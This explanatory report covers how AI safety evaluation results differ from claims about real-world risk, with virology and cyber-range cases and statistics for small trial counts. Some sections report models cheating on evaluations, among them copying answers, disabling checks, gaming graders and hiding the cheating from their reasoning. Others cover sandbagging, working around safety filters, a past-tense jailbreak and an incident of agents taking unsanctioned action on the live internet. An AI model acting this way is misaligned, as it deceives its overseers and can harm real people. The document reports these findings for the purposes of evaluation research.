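# Distinguishing measured model performance from inferred real-world risk in AI safety reports

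## What a safety report can be claiming

An AI safety report describes how an AI model behaved in tests and how dangerous its developer, or an outside examiner, believes it to be. The most common form is the system card, which a company publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, on a separate schedule, that cover all its models together. Such documents build on a safety framework, in which a company says in advance how it will manage risks as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most of this risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it.

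Much of a system card consists of results from evaluations, which are tests of an AI model under set conditions, scored by a stated rule. Readers tend to want to know whether the model makes some disaster more likely, which no evaluation measures directly. Inferring that risk from the results requires further premises about the model, its users, its safeguards and the defences an attack would meet.

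A safety report can make four kinds of statement. An observed result is what happened in an evaluation, including the conditions and the number of trials. A claim about the model attributes a lasting capability or propensity to it. A capability is what the model can do when it is well prompted, equipped and trying, while a propensity is how often it tends to behave in a given way in a given setting. A risk estimate gives the likelihood of a harm over a stated period and how bad it would be. A decision is something people do in response. The usual example is a threshold determination, in which a developer rules on whether a model has reached a level that triggers safeguards.

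| Kind of statement | An example from biology | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | The model outscored experts on a virology quiz | A rerun with a different outcome, or a scoring error |
| Claim about the model | It can give expert advice on virus experiments | Bad advice on problems unlike those in the quiz |
| Risk estimate | It raises the chance of an outbreak | Evidence about attackers, materials or defences |
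| Decision | It needs stronger safeguards | Reasons to think the decision unwise; it cannot be false |

### One virology test, followed through

The Virology Capabilities Test, supplied by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, has 322 questions on troubleshooting virus experiments. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 55.78% for that model, and Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1. These are observed results, and a reader can accept them without holding any view about bioterrorism.

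OpenAI uses the score as evidence on whether the model can give "meaningful assistance" to novices trying to create known biological threats. That is a claim about capability, and the score supports it only with linking assumptions, the premises needed to get from one kind of statement to the next. OpenAI states one of them when it "hypothesize[s]" that a main obstacle for such novices is learning laboratory work, above all troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people normally pick up by practice. It leaves others unstated in that passage, including that a model that can pick true statements from a list can also give sound advice without one, and that a novice would know what to ask and could carry out the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some reason for care in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that models had far surpassed PhD holders on its biology questions,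 but cautioned that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

A risk estimate needs many more premises, and the same test shows how much they matter. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to the organisers' summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

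The 1.5% estimate can't be taken as the current risk, because the experts gave it while imagining a score that most of them thought was years away, and a model from that future might well have other abilities too. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters after o3 had met the condition, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% once they learned that novices in a laboratory trial had gained no significant benefit from AI. The comparison between the two panels is loose, because they had different members and used different definitions of an outbreak. But the second panel lowered its own estimate after learning of new evidence on a linking assumption, with no change in any quiz score.

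A safety report can also explain a decision to add safeguards, which can be sound even if the capability claim behind it turns out to be false. OpenAI chose to treat Astra as "High" in biology because the model exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of its four evaluations. It called this a precaution, noted that two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and said that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Its reasoning did not rely on an estimate of how likely an outbreak was. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy such weapons. It applied the matching safeguards anyway, and judged that with them the remaining catastrophic risk was "low, but still not negligible". Bengio and colleagues report that several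 developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is not a finding that the models do help.

A decision that a model does not reach a risk level also needs evidence. Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a higher level, at which a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside examination of that ruling, found that it depends mostly on what the model failed to do in exercises with human testers, such as offer good strategic judgement.

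### Hazard, exposure and severity

Safety engineers settled on a vocabulary for these matters long before large AI models existed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take their definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for safety: risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a property or condition that can cause harm if something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Exposure is how often the situation arises in which it could do so. A live cable behind a locked door is as hazardous as one lying in a playground, and far less of a risk. In its simplest form the relation is a product:

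expected harm per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that one of them leads to harm × size of the harm

A dangerous capability is a hazard. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers set during training). Fable goes to the general public with filters that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos goes to vetted users with looser filters. A capability test of those weights gives the same result for both releases, but their exposure differs, so their risk may differ too.

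Exposure matters as much for propensities. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses involved working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or a few related lapses. How serious that rate is depends on the number of responses and on what the checks were protecting. Across ten million responses, a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 cases.

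A risk estimate also depends on how severe the harm would be. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a case in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the rise of 0.85 percentage points). Someone who accepted the same capability and probability, but thought such epidemics would kill a tenth as many people on average, would estimate 1,200 additional deaths a year.

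Ziosi and colleagues conclude that capability evaluations "alone cannot express risk". They also distinguish two stages of risk management that AI companies often conflate. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk evaluation compares that estimate with criteria set in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so two people can agree on the estimate but disagree about accepting the risk.

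### The same model in different hands

The chance of harm also depends on who is using the model. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) illustrates this with a gate and a ladder in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). The gate marks the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be. The ladder represents what the actor can use to get there: expertise, money, materials, staff, and access. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI can add others.

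A novice may gain more capability from a model than anyone else and still be far from able to build a weapon, because a model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges. An expert with a working laboratory may lack only one piece of know-how, and a model that provides it could enable them to succeed. A state weapons programme already has much of the knowledge and equipment it needs, so expert advice may add little, though Musheno cites research suggesting that AI could ease shortages of specialised knowledge in states that already have nuclear infrastructure.

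The claim that a model gives expert-level virology advice does not correspond to a single level of risk. CSIS recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, the obstacle that the model weakens, and the obstacles that remain. The risk also depends on how many such actors there are and what they want to do. There are far more novices than virologists, and very few people in either group want to start an epidemic.

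### Why results turn into risks on the page

Safety reports move from test results to claims about danger for practical reasons. Question sets are cheap, a company can rerun them on every new model, and they produce numbers that are easy to chart. More realistic studies are often slow and costly, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, especially when they need many qualified participants. Some of the most relevant tests would be unacceptable, such as carrying out a biological attack to measure its risk. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, therefore describes many safety metrics as proxies for the actual risk. It separates evaluations of whether a model is capable from evaluations of whether it is useful to somebody. Capability is usually easier to test.

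The habit extends beyond safety work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) analyses 28 deployments of AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems that scored well on standard tests often failed to deliver reliable value in use. One cause it identifies is "proxy displacement", in which people treat a convenient metric as a measure of something complex without evidence of construct validity (the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure).

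Another reason is that, for years, models scored low on dangerous tasks, and developers could justify a release by citing the low scores. In its system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI scored biological threats as "Low" because the model did not advance threat-creation capabilities enough to meet the company's "medium risk threshold". The evidence was how well experts and novices answered relevant questions with the model's help, so OpenAI was describing a finding about capability as a level of risk. This did little damage while models were weak, because a model that cannot do the component tasks, even when testers push it hard, is unlikely to get anyone close to a weapon. Once models began to outscore experts, the same tests could no longer provide that reassurance. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic still used the older wording, describing its evaluations as testing whether a model's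 capabilities cross "catastrophic risk thresholds".

### The evaluation gap

A model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap".

Many benchmarks don't measure the capability they are named after. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, let a model reach correct answers by shortcuts, which inflates its score. In some experiments, models have also underperformed during evaluations (sandbagging), which makes their scores too low. Because scores can be wrong in either direction, no fixed discount could correct them.

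Even a sound benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A report that gave only the benchmark scores would not have shown the difference.

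The remaining reason is that testers cannot foresee every way a widely used system will fail. For example, researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense could be enough to get around a model's safety training, and a test can include that trick only after someone has thought of it.

Evaluations still have value, because a result can be valid even if the broader claim built on it lacks support. The biochemist Steph Batalis makes this point in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), where she treats evaluations as experiments and asks what was measured and what claims that supports. For example, a laboratory test may correctly show that treated cells contain less of a certain protein without showing that they make less of it, since they might be breaking it down faster. Similarly, someone who picks Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome may be unable to name the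 capital of Laos without the list.

Batalis also cautions against reading too much into tests in which a model finds mistakes that someone has planted in a published protocol. Success there doesn't directly show that the model could help people work out why their own experiments failed. In one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, which the company lists under "wet lab capabilities", the model is given a description of the laboratory outcome caused by errors inserted into a published protocol and must provide the fix. Astra scored 41.36%, below OpenAI's threshold of 54%. Batalis's caution applies equally to this low score, because failing to repair planted errors is not direct evidence that the model would be useless in the lab.

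Her two questions apply at every link between a result and a risk. Evaluators need an exact record of what the evaluation measured before they make any claim about capability, and a separate argument before they infer behaviour in use from misbehaviour in a test. Only then can they ask how much the model helps a particular person compared with the next best means, and after that how much the added ability changes expected harm, given the attempts people make and the defences they meet. Events after release can then test the estimate. An argument that a risk is low depends on all these links, and so does the wording of the published claim.

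## Stating exactly what was measured

A result sentence reports what happened in an evaluation and adds no inference. "The model can hack company networks" adds the inference that the model has a lasting ability. "The model took over the simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts" is much closer, but it omits the model version, the tools the model had, the time limit and the definition of taking over. Changing any of these might have changed the number.

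A complete statement of a result often takes a short paragraph. It includes the model version, the state of the safeguards, the tools and prompts, and the time and money spent per attempt. It also includes the tasks and how the testers chose them, the number of trials, the scoring rule and the comparison group.

### Why each condition matters

Companies often keep training a model after naming it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later found that a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify exactly what was tested. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, advise testers to record the date of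 access, a digital fingerprint of the weights, the settings used to run the model and, if another AI model grades the answers, the version of that model.

Safeguards can completely change a result. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run that finished. The two GPT-6 Astra results are compatible because the refusal rate describes the protected product, while the network test describes the underlying model.

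Tools matter because a model usually works inside a harness, the software that passes it information, runs its commands and keeps it on task. The contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. The original ranking was accurate for models in the original harness but would have misled a reader who took it as a ranking of the models themselves.

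The limit on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model can use may decide whether an attempt counts as a failure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measured length by the time a human expert would need, and the estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's hardest network test in November 2026, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Under the February limit, testers would have stopped such a run about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure.

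The choice of tasks affects an average just as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's success rates on a set of hacking challenges as 63% for easy ones, 30% for medium, 39% for hard and zero for "elite". A set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard challenges would give an overall score of 44%, and adding as many elite ones would lower it to 33%, with no change in the model. The result also depends on what the testers provide at the start. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) specifies in a chart caption that the benchmark measures whether a model can develop a working exploit "given a vulnerability", so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

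Two scoring rules can produce very different scores for the same runs. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of its first ten attempts (30%), but it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%). The completion rate is more relevant to whether an attack would succeed, while the average number of steps can show progress long before any model finishes.

Finally, a score needs a comparison. GPT-6 Astra's 56% on the virology test would look mediocre to anyone who didn't know that expert virologists averaged 22%. If the comparison wasn't measured, the report has to mark it as an estimate. AISI's figure of 20 hours for a human to complete "The Last Ones", for example, is an estimate.

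### What a number of trials can show

The two results for Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 and then 6 of 10, look like a large improvement. Together they make nine successes in twenty attempts. Someone who dealt those nine successes out at random between two groups of ten would get a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. On these numbers alone, the newer checkpoint may be no better than the older one. (AISI had other evidence, since the newer one also completed a second range that no model had finished before.)

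A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is roughly the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the usual 95% interval is 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it is 26% to 88%.

Safety reports often contain a count of zero, and zeros are easy to over-read. Suppose a model goes through 300 trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate per trial is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

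(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

When a test records no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For 300 trials, that bound is 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely various failure rates were before the test.

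The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that fails on average once in a thousand trials has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without failing, so this test usually can't distinguish it from a model that never fails. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, so testing alone can seldom set a low enough bound on rare, catastrophic failures.

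Even the 1% depends on assumptions that a report should state. The calculation treats the trials as independent, each with the same chance of failure. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and ran each one ten times, and the model nearly always handles a given prompt the same way, they have closer to 30 trials than 300, and the bound for 30 trials is 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%. The trials must also be a fair sample of whatever the claim is about. Three hundred prompts written by a company's staff put a bound on failures for prompts like those, which may be unlike the ones a determined attacker would write. If the developer found failures in an earlier run, trained the model on the same prompts and then ran them again, a second run without failures is very little evidence of how the model handles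 new prompts.

### One success in many attempts

A model's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts can be far higher than its chance of succeeding in a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | At least once in 10 | At least once in 100 | At least once in 1,000 |
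|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once". How impressive that is depends on how many tries the model had at each challenge. If the challenges were equally difficult, a model with one try at each would need a 91% success rate per try to solve 20 on average. With ten tries at each, it would need only 21%.

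The formula also applies to safeguards. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak set. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a person who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though. A filter that blocks one version of a request may block all ten, while a person who learns from each refusal may have a better than 59% chance.

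An average success rate over many tasks isn't enough to work out how much repeated attempts would help. A model that succeeds in half of all attempts might have an even chance on every task, in which case ten tries at each would solve 99.9% of them. It might instead always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, so that extra tries wouldn't help. To distinguish these cases, a report needs to give results for each task, along with the number of tries.

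### Observed frequency and probability

Most safety benchmarks provide less than this. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 and found that 166, or 79%, use the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure. Few give confidence intervals, and some present the share as the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative, but the proportion would still be high even if they had miscoded many of the benchmarks.

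Their advice is to write "observed frequency", "empirical rate" or "sample proportion" instead. In safety engineering, a probability is an estimate that takes account of uncertainty, changing surroundings and failures that tend to occur together. A benchmark's pass rate includes none of that. It records how a model responded to a particular set of prompts, and calling it a probability invites people to apply it elsewhere. (Yu and colleagues also propose weighting such rates by how common each kind of request is in real use, which already goes beyond reporting a result.)

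AISI followed a similar practice when one of its own tests went wrong. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge run 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. That is 8% of all the runs, but not the rate for any one model. AISI published the count without turning it into a probability, writing that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

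Pass-fail scores also hide how severe each failure was, and better wording can't fix that. Two models that each fail 3 trials in 300 get identical scores, even if one was rude and the other gave usable instructions for a poison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on their creators' judgement or on labels produced by a language model, or give no reason. Graded scales also need care, because a harm rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one rated 2.

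### AISI's hardest network

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its most difficult cyber range (a simulated network on which testers can stage attacks safely). It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier AISI ranges had a weakness built in for models to find, but Zero Energy had "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

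AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times between November 10 and 13, with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. The model began each run with a connection to the network but no login details for it, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems without human help. It succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The network's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI defenders were active. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

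The word "completed" matters because GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding that run is reasonable if the model had nothing to do with the fault, but it changes the statistics. The 95% lower bound on the underlying success rate is 76% for 11 successes in 11 runs and 66% for 11 in 12. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 in 12, it is 78%. A perfect record over a dozen runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds under these conditions, but not that it always does.

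It also matters whether a figure comes from a typical run or the best one. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is based on a run that lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The five-hour figure is correct, but the median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range wasn't easy for every capable model. The setup error was in the range itself, so this older model presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

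AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's rating of both newer models as "Critical" for cyber capability, which is a claim about the models. The NCSC moved on to risk. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". Both conclusions may well be right, but they need support from outside the 23 successful runs, which left a good deal unmeasured. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out most of the caveats from AISI's technical report:

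- How the models perform with safeguards on, which is how the public meets them.
- Whether they would succeed against defenders who watch the network and respond. A median run of 15 hours might give such a team time to notice something.
- How often they would have succeeded without the setup error. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
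- How they would do on an ordinary company's network. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. It also has no real users and no neglected old equipment, either of which could make a real network easier to enter.
- Whether they could achieve other goals. The test ended once the model had administrator control, and success at that is not a measurement of theft, sabotage or staying hidden for months.
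- How much they would help a human attacker.
- How well they could do at their best. AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on these results.

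## From a test score to what the model can do

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. "GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small, hardened network" is a broader claim because it also covers untested networks. Inferring it from these runs requires assuming that the test measured the ability named in the claim and that nothing else raised or lowered the score.

### Whether the test measures the ability

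Psychologists have long tested traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They assess the construct validity of a test in parts, which the virology test can illustrate:

- Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole ability. The 322 questions are about troubleshooting virus experiments, so they support a claim about troubleshooting better than one about virology as a whole.
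- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same ability. GPT-6 Astra far outscored experts on the virology test but missed OpenAI's threshold for repairing faulty lab protocols. One model's results can't establish a correlation, but they are a reason to check whether both tests measure the same skill.
- Discriminant validity is the absence of strong agreement with tests of different abilities. If the virology test ranked models in the same order as a law exam, the scores might reflect general skill at exams.
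- Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance outside the test, such as whether the model's advice rescues a real experiment.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats all four as parts of construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) counts content and predictive validity separately but covers much the same questions.

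The evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond the score. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim they consider is that a model can answer such questions accurately. Supporting that claim requires questions that cover the three subjects fairly and a result that holds on similar questions. Experts wrote the questions, which helps, but the selection may still favour some subfields.

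A wider claim is that the model can answer graduate-level science questions in general, including ones that aren't multiple choice. This claim needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on such questions, such as a correlation with scores on real graduate exams. The paper that introduced GPQA has no such evidence. The widest claim, that the model has a general ability to reason, also needs evidence that the questions test reasoning rather than memorised facts. The narrow claim may still be sound even if the widest one fails. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

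Claims about general abilities are especially hard to support because researchers have no agreed account of how one AI ability relates to another. Cronbach and Meehl called such an account a nomological network, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that their approach suits AI research best. Without such a network, an evaluator can't assume that a model good at reasoning about physics will also reason well about psychology.

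A benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often gave quite different rankings. Benchmarks of supposedly distinct capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, gave such similar rankings that they may not be measuring distinct things. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model could get it wrong through either prejudice or poor reasoning.

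Weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove they are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several things. The comparison left out multi-step tests, which are common in cybersecurity.

Few benchmark designers make these checks themselves. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 35% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review doesn't cover tests that companies keep in-house. Checking a benchmark in these ways matters most when models score close together, as they now often do. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which barely separated the leading models.

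Tests of dangerous abilities have similar weaknesses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applied Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control. None had high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the same result outside the test. Two studies of whether models can copy themselves to other computers had conflicting results. Studies that reported self-knowledge in models couldn't distinguish it from memorised text. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ. Uuk and colleagues add that a sufficiently realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly.

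### What makes a score too high

Even a well-designed test can produce a misleading score. To find out why a model passed or failed, evaluators can read the log, or transcript, which records step by step what the model received, wrote and did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pass or fail result alone leaves out this information, and it catalogues the faults that evaluators have found by reading logs.

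A model may score well on a test because the questions leaked into its training data and it remembers the answers. The log might show a correct answer without the work needed to reach it, but a model can also write plausible working for an answer it remembers. Testing the model on new questions is a better check. Bean and colleagues note that scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped significantly when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind.

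A model can also look up answers during the test, which is easier to spot because the log shows its searches and the pages it opened. Many cybersecurity tests reuse challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players solve hacking puzzles to find a hidden string called the flag. People often publish solutions after a competition ends. In *CTFusion* (2026), an AI agent with web access solved 24.07% of a set of old challenges, while the original version of the agent solved 12.59%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published solution.

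Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. In one of their cyber tests, models were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability, but in at least 4.8% of logs they passed by flooding the server with traffic until it crashed. In a coding test, some models disabled the checks their code had to pass. A reviewer can see such actions in a log, but needs to know the model's instructions to judge whether it broke them.

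Other shortcuts are harder to classify. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code. The agent gave the correct answer, but the log showed that it had read the result from a text file without running the code.

Every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates measure attempts, not inflated scores, because AISI has people review the logs behind its published results. Asking the model is no substitute for that review, because when questioned afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning.

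Cheating can raise scores substantially when nobody checks for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 challenges from Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, and audited every log. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed in 41.5% of attempts, but in only 26.1% did they pass with no sign of cheating. The researchers defined cheating broadly and, in these runs, did not forbid searching the web for solutions.

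The same experiment suggests that 26.1% understates the models' true ability. When the prompt told models to solve the challenges legitimately, their clean passes rose to about 36% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20 out of 23. A model that cheats on a challenge might have been able to solve it honestly, so a cheated pass is better treated as missing data than as a failure. A rerun with clear rules or without web access can supply the missing data.

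Clues in multiple-choice options can also raise a score considerably. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and then guesses, will score 50% on average without knowing any of the answers. The log may show the model eliminating options, or it may contain only the letter it chose. Asking the same questions without the options is a more direct test of what the model knows. The format can matter more than the subject. Desai and colleagues found that a multiple-choice benchmark of refusal produced a ranking of models closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free answers.

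### What makes a score too low

A low score may reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the model to show its full capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Such problems often appear in logs as repeated error messages or calls to missing tools. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

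Small budgets are also easy to spot, because the log stops at the limit while the model is still working. In one analysis that Kirgis and colleagues cite, each tenfold increase in the token budget, up to 50 million tokens, raised scores on cyber tasks by roughly the same amount.

Sometimes the model declines to do the task. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, looked for refusals and tool faults in the logs of safety tests. A model may refuse explicitly or just stop engaging with the task. Automatic scoring counts both as failures, though neither shows that the model lacks the ability. Someone who removes the model's safeguards might get it to cooperate.

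The test may contain errors. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline version of τ-Bench, in which an AI agent handles customer requests under a written company policy. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the policy, ambiguous instructions and database errors. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model would get right five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. This implies that the models averaged under 2% on the faulty half.

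The search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so mistaking a hard but fair task for a faulty one would have inflated the corrected score. But a separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the first list. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, but the human reviewers considered 12 of them sound, so evaluators who use AI to read logs need to check a sample of its judgements by hand.

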